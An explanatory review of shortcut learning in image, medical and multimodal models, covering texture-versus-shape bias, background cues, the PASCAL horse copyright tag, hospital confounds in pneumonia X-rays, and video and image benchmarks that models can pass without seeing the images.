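For an image of a cat repainted with elephant skin, "cat" counts as a shape decision and "elephant" as a texture decision. The shape share is the number of shape decisions divided by the total number of shape and texture decisions. It excludes all other answers and the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

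| | Followed shape (%) | Followed texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9 | 4.1 |
| AlexNet | 42.9 | 57.1 |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2 | 68.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 77.9 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2 | 82.8 |

When the researchers told a separate group of people to ignore shape and name the texture, that group still chose shape quite often. A network trained on Open Images, a different photo collection from ImageNet, showed a similar preference for texture to the ImageNet-trained networks. Researchers still measure shape bias with the same ratio, as in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025).

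### Training on repainted photographs

If networks rely on texture because it is enough to classify photographs, they should learn to use other features when it isn't. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. This mostly preserved the outlines, but the texture no longer indicated the category. On these images, the network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses 10.0% of the time, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50.

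Training on the repainted photographs raised ResNet-50's shape share on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. The network's design had not changed, so it was evidently capable of using shape, but its earlier training had not required it.

Geirhos and colleagues also reported that a shape-based network is more accurate and more robust, but the evidence for this is weaker. They trained one ResNet-50 on both repainted and ordinary photographs, then on ordinary ones alone. Its ImageNet accuracy was 76.7%, against 76.1% for the standard network, and its score for locating objects in another dataset was 75.1, against 70.7. The network trained only on repainted photographs, which had the 81% shape share, reached only 60.2% on ImageNet and 70.6 at locating objects. It was more accurate than the standard network on images with noise or low contrast but less accurate on blurred ones, and its average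 error on a standard set of 15 image corruptions was slightly higher (77.3 against 76.7). The network trained on both kinds of photograph, without the further training on ordinary ones, had the lowest error, 69.3. A preference for shape could explain these gains, but more varied training data could explain them equally well.

The network trained on repainted photographs also did well on ordinary ones, and its five best guesses included the right category 82.6% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues took this as a sign that shape-based features carry over. But they had started with a network already trained on ImageNet, so some of that ability may have come from the earlier training.

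### Giving texture less room

Style transfer covers the whole image with texture, including the white background, while the object's outline takes up only part of the image. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) suspected that this imbalance determined the result.

The researchers first tested the idea on artificial images made from ten features: three shapes, three textures and four coloured circles. Each class was a pair of features, such as a plus sign with a blue circle. After training a small convolutional network, they showed it features from two different classes together and recorded which class it predicted. The network relied more on features that covered more pixels. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, this bias reversed. With size controlled, the network had no general bias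 towards shape, texture or colour. It also relied less on features that varied more within a class, resembled a feature of another class, or were sometimes missing.

Wolff and Wolff then edited the original cue-conflict images and gave them to a standard ResNet-50 without retraining it.

| Change to the images | Shape share (%) | Images named by shape or texture (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 65.8 |
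| Background made white | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Background made white, cut-off objects removed | 72.8 | 66.5 |
| Background made white, object at half size | 87.7 | 57.1 |
| Background made white, object at quarter size | 89.1 | 42.7 |

Clearing the background alone turned a texture preference into a shape preference. It also gave the object a crisp outline, so the edit may have strengthened the shape cue as well as weakening the texture cue. There is no obvious rule for how strong each cue should be in a fair comparison. Another weakness of the ratio is that it ignores a third or more of the images, as the last column shows.

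Geirhos and colleagues had seen a hint of this in a control experiment. When they filled plain silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' texture preference was weaker.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise the same objection about image area and add two more. The texture pictures also contain colour and small shapes, so a boat repainted with a chair texture includes recognisable parts of a chair. The icons people clicked on showed outlines, which may have steered them towards shape. More fundamentally, they argue that the cue a network follows when shape and texture conflict may just be more conspicuous, and need not be the one it relies on in ordinary photographs.

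To measure reliance on shape, texture and colour, they weakened one kind of information at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. They cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt global shape, or used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

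| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP ViT, trained with captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

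Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and rely mainly on local shape. ResNet-50 relied on local shape much less when it was trained with a more modern procedure, which included more varied alterations of the training images.

The comparison between columns is not fully reliable. At nearly the same settings, the researchers found that smoothing left about 52% of the texture, whereas shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left only about 18% of the shape. The network may have lost less accuracy under smoothing because the filter removed less. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge both the leftover texture and such side effects.

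Comparisons within a column are safer because the alteration is the same for people and networks. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by about a fifth and people's by about a fiftieth. So the network depended on fine surface detail more than people did, even though disrupting local shape reduced its accuracy more than smoothing did.

Networks of the same design relied on different features when trained on other kinds of image. Those trained on aerial and satellite pictures were impaired most by smoothing, which makes sense for categories such as fields and residential areas. Those trained on several medical datasets depended heavily on colour.

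### What is left of texture bias

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often can't identify the textures in the cue-conflict images. Their participants' agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also point out that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape share as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

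Their replacement test has 6,000 images from 20 categories. Ten categories, such as hourglass, are easy to recognise by shape, and the other ten, such as strawberry, by texture. A network scores 1 if the correct label is its first choice out of all ImageNet categories, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score, compared with 0.77 on the original test. But the new images show each cue in isolation, so the two figures measure different things. A network could recognise shapes and textures equally well and still follow texture when the two conflict. The near-even result also depends on which categories the researchers chose.

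The original result has held up. Wolff and Wolff repeated the test and got almost the same shape share for ResNet-50. The excess of texture in the images cannot explain the gap between networks and people, because people saw the same images and followed shape. The icons might explain some of that gap. Burgert and colleagues removed them but did not use conflict images, so their experiment doesn't settle the question.

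Convolutional networks' preference for texture over shape changes with the background, the training images and the training procedure, so the broader claim that they are inherently texture-biased has not held up. But older networks with basic training did rely on small-scale detail much more than people do. Whether to call this detail "texture" or "local shape" depends partly on how the terms are defined. Geirhos and colleagues count a crowd of bottles as a texture, although each bottle in it has a shape.

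### Newer networks and whole shapes

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. In Burgert and colleagues' results, an ordinary vision transformer performed much like ResNet-50 with modern training, although this design might seem to favour whole shapes. CLIP, which learned by matching images to their captions, came closest to people.

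*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether networks recognize whole shapes. The researchers used an image generator to make sets of sixteen square pieces that form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Since both pictures contain the same pieces, small-scale detail alone can't identify them both. A network gets credit for a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on about 1.2% of pairs (one in 81).

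Among 86 networks, ResNet-50 scored 16.7% and a vision transformer trained on category labels scored 23.6%. SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained on images and captions, scored 77.8%, although the two transformers were about equally accurate on ImageNet (76.4% and 75.0%). One version of DINOv2, a transformer that learned from images without labels or captions, scored 61.1%. The best networks approached human scores. Networks limited to small patches scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the joins between pieces evidently don't reveal the answer.

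The best networks generally had much more training data too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the captions. But more data alone does not seem to be enough, because none of the convolutional networks trained on around a billion images were among the best.

Doshi and colleagues also restricted which patches could exchange information in DINOv2's middle layers. The model's score collapsed when patches could exchange information only with close neighbours, but hardly changed when they could exchange it only with distant ones.

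Training on repainted photographs greatly raised the shape share but had little or no effect on this test. Apparently, a network can rely less on texture without getting better at recognising whole shapes. Kim and colleagues also found that caption-trained networks and DINOv2 preferred shape on their new test, while results on the original test were unclear for two of the three caption-trained networks. The gap here is in the diagnostic test, because researchers had read the shape share as a measure of how well a network recognises shapes, but something else also raises it.

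### Objects on the wrong background

Networks that did well on the anagrams also tended to rely more on the object than on its background. Doshi and colleagues made this comparison with a test from *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020). *Noise or Signal* grouped part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, including dog, bird, insect and vehicle, and separated objects from backgrounds using boxes annotators had drawn around the objects.

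First they covered each object with strips of its own background. Networks trained on these pictures classified roughly 40% to 50% of them correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. This is a partial-input baseline for photographs. Some of the score may come from the size of the covered area, which hints at the size of the object. A network trained on objects against black, which could not have learned anything about backgrounds, scored about 23% on the background pictures.

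To see whether networks trained on whole photographs use the background, Xiao and colleagues cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Some backgrounds came from photographs of the same class and others from a random class. Both versions have the rough edges of cut-and-paste work, so the difference between them should come from the background. ResNet-50's results depended on its training:

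| ResNet-50 trained on | Same-class background (%) | Random background (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with its 1,000 categories | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| Photographs of the nine classes | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |

Across all the networks tested, the gap was 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues expected ImageNet's finer categories or larger number of images to explain the difference, but varying each separately had little effect on the gap.

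Two of their figures sound more alarming than these gaps. Networks classified about 35% of images correctly in the original but incorrectly on a random background. The researchers say that networks "require" the background for these images, but the new background or the pasting itself may have caused the errors. For 87.5% of objects, the researchers could find at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This is a worst case and not a typical error rate, as with the distracting sentences that Jia and Liang selected for doing the most damage. Some single backgrounds did cause errors on many objects, and one taken from an insect photograph made a network answer "insect" for about half of all other objects.

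Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet were better at using backgrounds, but they were also better at recognising objects and less easily misled by backgrounds.

Training on objects with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs, because it removed a cue that carries real information. People use backgrounds too, especially when an object is blurred or partly hidden. Backgrounds are therefore a shortcut only to the extent that a network relies on them despite clear evidence from the object, as happened in the tests with random backgrounds.

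### The tag on the horse photographs

Some cues in photographs have nothing to do with the objects shown. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found one in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs and 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse pictures had a copyright tag along the bottom, usually in the left corner, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

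Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers. One was a neural network that had first trained on ImageNet. The other was an older type, a Fisher vector classifier, which computes statistics of small patches separately for several areas of the image. On horses their scores were almost equal, at 81.6 for the network and 80.5 for the older classifier. (The measure, average precision, is high when a classifier ranks the pictures with horses above the rest.)

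The researchers then used a method that traces a classifier's output score back through its calculations and assigns each pixel a share of it. A heatmap of these shares indicates which parts of the image contributed most to the score. The horse and rider contributed most to the neural network's score, while the corner with the tag often contributed most to the older classifier's.

A heatmap only suggests an explanation, so the researchers tested it by editing images. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the tag had almost no effect on the neural network. These tests used selected images, so they don't show how much of the score of 80.5 depended on the tag.

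The tag can't have been the only cue, since about four-fifths of the horse pictures lacked it. When the researchers grouped similar heatmaps automatically, they found four patterns for horses: the horse with its rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles and other surroundings of riding competitions. The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water below them, and it mislabelled a shipwreck on land as an aeroplane.

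Lapuschkin and colleagues think the older classifier was prone to this because it processed areas of the image separately, which made a mark in a fixed place easy to use, and because it learned from a small dataset. The neural network had already learned about horses and similar animals from ImageNet, but it used a different shortcut for aeroplanes. The researchers had made the pictures square by repeating the pixels at the border, which usually added plain blue strips to pictures of aeroplanes, and the network had learned to use these strips as a sign of an aeroplane.

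The title refers to a horse called Hans who seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on the questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see them.

### Guessing which collection a picture came from

Many marks of a picture's origin are harder to see than the horse tag, so researchers test for them by training a classifier to identify which dataset a picture came from. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced this test in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), using pictures from twelve well-known datasets. Their classifier identified the source of new pictures correctly 39% of the time, while guessing would give about 8%. All twelve datasets were supposed to sample the visual world, and if they had sampled it in the same way, the classifier could not have beaten chance.

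Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He repeated the test in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) with three much larger and more varied collections of pictures from the web. A modern network identified which collection a new picture came from 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. When they drew all three sets from a single collection, accuracy on new pictures was at chance, so the network had not just memorised its training examples. The bigger collections evidently still differed from one another, which also matters when researchers re-create a test set such as ImageNet's from new photographs.

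A model that can recognize which collection an image came from can use the source as a shortcut when the source predicts the label. This often happens in medicine, because hospitals treat different kinds of patients. The ability is harmless when every category comes from the same mixture of sources.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% of those from Indiana University's network.

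A network trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 images from the NIH and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue it used was the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. A network trained to detect pneumonia could therefore score well on a mixture of X-rays from both hospitals by recognising the hospital.

Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a rule ignores the lungs and ranks every X-ray from Mount Sinai above every one from NIH. In the combined data, 91% of X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from NIH. The rule orders a pair correctly when the X-ray with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH, which happens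 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time by chance. Its AUC is therefore about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on the test images.

Their network, trained on X-rays from both hospitals, got these results:

| Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
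| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The middle rows suggest that the network's score of 0.931 on the combined data overstated its ability from the start. Within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it scored no better than the 0.815 it got in Indiana. The gap between the two scores is usually described as a drop in performance at a new hospital, but these results suggest that the network was no worse at reading X-rays there.

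The fall alone would be weak evidence, because Indiana had just 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The institutions had also produced their labels differently. Zech and colleagues therefore created training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each. When it was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the combined test. When it was ten times as common at one hospital, the network's score rose on the combined test but not in Indiana.

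This problem was extreme during the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers in a hurry often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other people from another, so knowing an image's source was almost enough to know the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that then-recent networks trained on such data relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts, including patient positioning and text on the image, as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few models fit for clinical use.

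DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing a network at a new hospital can fail to reveal a shortcut. For example, if hospitals everywhere use portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients, a network that recognises the machine will do well at the new hospital too.

Another approach is to look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to respond only to a particular property, such as sharpness or contrast. If one of these networks can separate infected from uninfected patients in a dataset, a diagnostic model trained on that dataset could use the property as a shortcut. The networks found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

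## Current benchmarks that can be passed with part of the question missing

The pneumonia networks learned to recognise hospitals by training on X-rays from the same collections later used to test them, and most of the earlier text models similarly learned a benchmark's cues from its training split. Developers usually test today's large models on a benchmark without first training them on it, but these models can still answer many questions about pictures they have not been given, and many multiple-choice items with the question removed. A milder form of the problem appeared in 2015, in a benchmark of questions about photographs.

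### Questions about photographs

In visual question answering, a model gets a picture and a question about it, such as what sport the people are playing. Antol, Agrawal and colleagues (2015) introduced the best-known early benchmark in *VQA*. They asked crowdworkers to write questions that would stump a smart robot but any person could answer from the picture. A network given only the questions still scored 50.4%, compared with 57.8% for a version also given the photographs. People guessing without the photographs scored about 41%.

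Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2017) explained much of this in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was right for 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. As with SQuAD, the workers wrote each question while looking at the answer, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless they can see one.

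To weaken these language priors, as researchers call them, Goyal and colleagues built VQA v2 from pairs of pictures. For each question, a worker looked through 24 pictures similar to the original and picked one for which the same question had a different answer. A model that ignores the pictures has to give the same answer for both, so it can be right about only one.

A question-only network scored 48.2% on the old test and 41.4% on the new one, then 43.0% after training on the new data. Pairing can only limit a question-only score to roughly 50%, not push it to zero, so the modest fall is less disappointing than it looks. A stronger network that used both picture and question fell from 60.4% to 54.2%, and regained most of the loss when Goyal and colleagues retrained it on the paired data. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) recounts a later test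 in which Agrawal and colleagues changed the mix of answers between training and testing, which showed how heavily models relied on the mix they were trained on.

### Where an untrained model finds its cues

The networks of 2017 had to learn from VQA's training questions that "tennis" was a good guess, whereas a large language model already has a great deal of information about what is likely in a photograph or a video. *Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) identifies four groups of video questions that models could answer from text alone. The table gives one example of each.

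| Question | Right answer | How a model can get it without the video |
|---|---|---|
| How does the cookie change after being decorated? | It becomes more colorful | The word "decorated" implies it |
| What does the person rely on for support while descending the cliffside? | A rope | People who climb down cliffs use ropes |
| In which direction is the person pouring the cooking oil? | Into the wok | The other options, such as the floor and the sink, would waste the oil |
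| What is the cat doing in the video? | Grooming itself | Cats often do this, so the guess happens to be right |

World knowledge can be enough to answer most of a test. *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026) tests models on questions about videos of dementia care. The four models that did best without the videos scored between 82.3% and 84.8%. Adding the videos changed their scores by at most 1.8 points and lowered two of them. Two weaker models scored 62.5% and 53.2% from text alone and gained 12.5 and 6.7 points with the videos. The stronger models therefore hardly needed the videos, presumably because they had already learned what good care looks like.

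Wrong answer options can also give away the right one. Zhang and colleagues cite a question whose options include ordinary locations, such as "under a car", and one oddly specific choice, the back of a Spider-Man with four robotic arms. A wrong answer is unlikely to be that specific, so a model can pick the correct option without seeing the film.

Some regularities come from how people construct a test. MM-UPD and TUBench test whether a model notices that a question about an image has no answer. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) gave a model only the questions and options, then trained a small classifier on its internal activations. On MM-UPD, the classifier separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 90.2% accuracy. TUBench includes unanswerable questions about tables, made by blanking out cells, and a classifier that received the image without the question was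 right on over 99% of these items. Both classifiers are partial-input baselines trained on the benchmark itself, so they show that cues exist but not that models without that training use them. On He and Chen's own benchmark, a text-only classifier scored 48%, but they had already removed questions that such a classifier could predict.

The test items may also have appeared in the web pages the model trained on, which researchers call contamination. This shortcut is unusual because the item doesn't need to contain any hint of the answer. A model that has memorised the answer to a question about a photograph doesn't need the photograph, so a text-only test can't distinguish contamination from world knowledge. Zhang and colleagues say contamination may have raised the text-only scores they measured, but they don't estimate by how much.

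New material can reduce this risk. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of Polish language and culture in which nearly 30% of the pictures came from the annotators' private collections. Those pictures cannot have been in training data taken from the web, though the facts behind the questions may have been.

Training on pictures or sound can strengthen a model's tendency to answer from text. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026) compared audio models with the language models they were built from. Without the sound, most of the audio models scored higher on audio benchmarks than those language models, so the additional training seems to have made them better at answering from text alone. Something similar may happen with video. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini could answer 30.9% of a popular set of 263,071 training questions from text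 alone. When they trained a smaller model only on the other questions, it scored up to 6.2 points higher on video benchmarks than after training on the whole set.

### Image benchmarks without the images

Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) audited 18 widely used image benchmarks, totaling 23,250 items, in *MMGist*. They removed the images and had five models from different companies answer each item eight times. The average score was 66.7% on AI2D, which asks about diagrams from school science, and 51.2% on MMMU, which asks college-level questions about charts, figures and other images. Yuan and colleagues trace such scores to wording that leaves only one plausible answer and to facts the models already know.

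Guessing accounts for part of any multiple-choice score, about 25 points when there are four options. Yuan and colleagues therefore also checked items individually and discarded those the models answered correctly in more than half of their text-only attempts, or more than 80% for yes-or-no questions. This removed 9,465 items, or 40.7% of the total. The five models were mostly their companies' smaller, cheaper ones, so the best models could probably have answered more items from the text alone.

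Singla and colleagues got a very different result with 540 images from 21 public benchmarks, including AI2D. Six small open models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it. They conclude that the questions cannot be answered from text alone. But 5% is far below chance on a multiple-choice test, so a score that low can only come from written answers or from models that decline to guess. Either way, it is weak evidence of how well models would do without the image if they had to pick one of four options. Singla and colleagues also did not run this test on the large commercial models.

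Audio benchmarks have the same weakness as image benchmarks. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* found that most models kept over 60% of their score without the audio. That figure is somewhat inflated because it isn't corrected for guessing. On a four-option test, a model that normally scores 60% would keep about 42% of its score by guessing alone.

### One model, two scores on Video-MME

Fu, Dai and colleagues (2024) tried to keep questions that can be answered without the video out of *Video-MME*. Researchers watched 900 videos and wrote three questions about each, with four options per question. Fu and colleagues then gave the questions without the videos to Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model of the time, and sent any it could answer back to their writers for revision. For example, a question about the greatest achievement of Argentina's number 10 in 2022 needs no video, because the answer is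 obviously the World Cup. Fu and colleagues reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro got less than 15% right without the videos and 75.0% with them.

Two years later, Zhang and colleagues gave the same model the questions and options without the videos, and it scored 41.4%. Their explanation is that earlier Gemini models often refused to answer questions about videos they had not received. They therefore added a few sentences to the prompt, telling the model that the video was unavailable and that it must choose the most plausible option and not refuse.

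The original score of under 15% should have looked suspicious, because picking options at random gives 25%. A model that scores below 15% either often picked no option or somehow favored wrong ones. If Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on 41.4% of the questions it answered, a score of 15% would mean that it answered only 36% of all questions and refused the rest. Refusals are scored as wrong answers, so the first test partly measured how often the model guessed instead of refusing.

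Refusals may not explain the whole difference. Fu and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find the questions that needed revising, which would lower that model's score on the finished test even if the revised questions were no harder for other models. If "question-only" meant that the model was not given the answer options either, it also had much less information. Zhang and colleagues show that the low score did not measure what the model could do without the video, but their experiment does not separate these causes.

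Zhang and colleagues also ran text-only tests of other models, on Video-MME and two further benchmarks:

| Text only | Video-MME (%) | Video-MMMU (%) | MMVU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 39.2 | 29.8 | 48.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.0 | 37.9 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

GPT-OSS-120B, a language model that cannot process images or video, scored 45.0% on Video-MME. That is higher than the 39.9% Fu and colleagues had reported for Video-LLaVA, an early video model that was given the videos.

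Zhang and colleagues conclude that 40% to 60% of the questions in popular video benchmarks can be answered from text alone. That figure includes lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. By this rough correction, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 58.2% on Video-MME from text alone, could work out about 44% of the answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 41.4%, could work out about 22%. These shares are still large, given that the test's makers tried to bring them to zero.

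They also argue that progress on these benchmarks comes mainly from better language skills, because newer and larger models gain no more from the video than older ones did, and sometimes less. The gain is the score with the video minus the score without it, so the largest possible gain shrinks as models get better at guessing without the video. A model that scores 39.2% from text alone can gain at most 60.8 points, and one that scores 58.2% can gain at most 41.8. Vision could therefore have improved somewhat even if the gain stayed flat.

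The filter that Fu and colleagues used was also limited by the model it relied on. *MMBench* (2023) had applied a similar filter to questions about images, using three leading language models. *DataVista* (2026) screened 28,897 candidate questions about data videos and discarded 75.5% of them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 55.6% of a sample of the remaining questions from the text alone. It answered 85.6% of the discarded ones, so the filter had removed the easiest cases.

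### 115 video benchmarks under one test

In *Video-Index*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether Video-MME was unusual by taking about 300 questions from each of 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks. They first gave models only the answer options, then added the question, then the answers to other items in the same benchmark, then a single frame or written captions, and finally the frames in shuffled order or a short piece of the video.

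The exploitability of a benchmark B is the best score that any of these restricted models reaches, minus chance:

ε(B) = max acc(a) − c

Here acc(a) is the accuracy of restricted model a, and c is the accuracy expected from guessing. Song and colleagues say that a benchmark "breaks" when ε(B) comes within five points of s − c, where s is the score of a reference model given 32 frames. The c terms cancel, so a benchmark breaks when some restricted model scores at least s minus five points.

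By this rule, 17 benchmarks broke when the model got only the answer options, 13 more when it also got the question, and another 5 when it could use the answers to other items. So 35 of the 115 broke before any model had received any frames. Only 38 did not break at any level.

The rule treats two quite different situations alike, as some of their results make clear:

| Benchmark | Guessing (%) | Question and options only (%) | With 32 frames (%) |
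|---|---|---|---|
| MMR-V | 9.6 | 56.0 | 55.6 |
| Video-MME | 25.0 | 56.7 | 70.2 |
| TOMATO | 19.9 | 19.0 | 43.4 |
| MMSI-Video-Bench | 24.2 | 28.7 | 28.3 |

On MMR-V, a model can score nearly six times chance from the text alone, and adding the frames doesn't improve its score. The frames don't help on MMSI-Video-Bench either, but both scores are close to chance, so the test was too hard for this model. Song and colleagues note that many benchmarks that could be passed with the options alone also had scores close to chance. Those that could be passed with the question text mostly had reference scores far above chance, which makes them better evidence of shortcuts. The text of TOMATO, which tests reasoning about the order of events, reveals almost nothing about the answers.

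Of the 89 benchmarks released in 2025 and 2026, 34% broke before any model received a frame, compared with 19% of the 26 older ones. With so few older benchmarks, this difference could be due to chance. It is more striking among the 18 that broke on the question text or on the answers to other items, 17 of which were new. Song and colleagues suggest that recent benchmark makers rely on language models to write or polish questions, which can leave the answer recoverable from the text. That would fit a result from natural language inference, where hypotheses written by GPT-4 had stronger artifacts than those written by crowdworkers.

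Models can score well on a benchmark without the ability it is named for, even when they need to see the images. Across the 51 benchmarks for which Song and colleagues had the data, models kept a median of 96% of their score when they got the video frames in random order. On 6 of the 15 benchmarks whose makers claim to test reasoning about time, models kept more than 90% of their score with the frames shuffled.

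Song and colleagues also treat a text-only score ten or more points below chance as a sign of a problem with the answer format. Gemini 1.5 Pro's original text-only score on Video-MME would have met that criterion.

### Naming the instrument

Surgeons use each instrument for only a few purposes, so a question that names the instrument, such as "What action is the bipolar performing?", gives away part of the answer. That example comes from *SurgCheck*, in which Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,933 frames of videos of keyhole gallbladder operations. They wrote many of the questions in two versions, with the same picture and the same right answer. One version names the instrument or body part. The other points to it with a red box, an arrow, its position in the picture or a description such as "the tool used by the operator's right hand".

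They trained five models on questions that included the names, then tested those models on both versions of the questions. They also tested four models without this training.

| Model | Trained, names given (%) | Trained, names removed (%) | Untrained, names given (%) | Untrained, names removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PitVQA-Net | 74.1 | 66.8 | – | – |
| EndoChat | 62.4 | 55.2 | 18.2 | 16.4 |
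| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.4 | 66.7 | 28.1 | 24.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 71.2 | 63.2 | 23.1 | 22.7 |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 77.6 | 73.9 | 20.6 | 21.7 |

Every trained model lost between 3.7 and 8.0 points. These averages understate the effect on the questions that changed, because three of the eight question types never mentioned a name and were identical in both versions. Among the untrained models, only Qwen lost more than two points, though their scores were already too low to fall much further. SurgCheck is therefore mostly an example of the older problem of models learning a cue from a benchmark's training questions.

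Shin and colleagues interpret the losses as evidence that the models relied on the names. But the models had trained only on questions with names, so part of the loss may have come from their lack of practice with questions about red boxes. The losses were largest for boxes and arrows and smallest for descriptions in words, which is what unfamiliar markings would produce. In a second test, which avoids this objection, Shin and colleagues kept the original questions and removed the pictures. The models did almost as well as before at naming the action and the body part it was directed at.

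### Choosing an answer without the question

Models can score well from the options alone on text benchmarks too. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the answer options from three well-known tests, including MMLU, which covers school and university subjects. The models beat the majority-class baseline in 11 of 12 cases, by up to 33 points. Nobody had trained them on these options, whereas the Story Cloze Test classifier had learned the style of wrong endings.

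Balepur and colleagues looked for the cause and found no evidence that memorised test items alone explained the scores. Some options look more likely than others in isolation, but that was not enough to explain the scores either, so the models seem to have compared the options with one another. The models could sometimes infer the missing question from the options. For instance, four options that are all dates of battles make some questions much more likely than others. But this inference did not fully explain the scores.

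Song and colleagues tested 115 video benchmarks. On 78 of them, the answer options alone were enough to score significantly above chance, by as much as 63 points. Shuffling the options also led a small open model to change its answer on 37% of the items in the median benchmark, even though it had the video.

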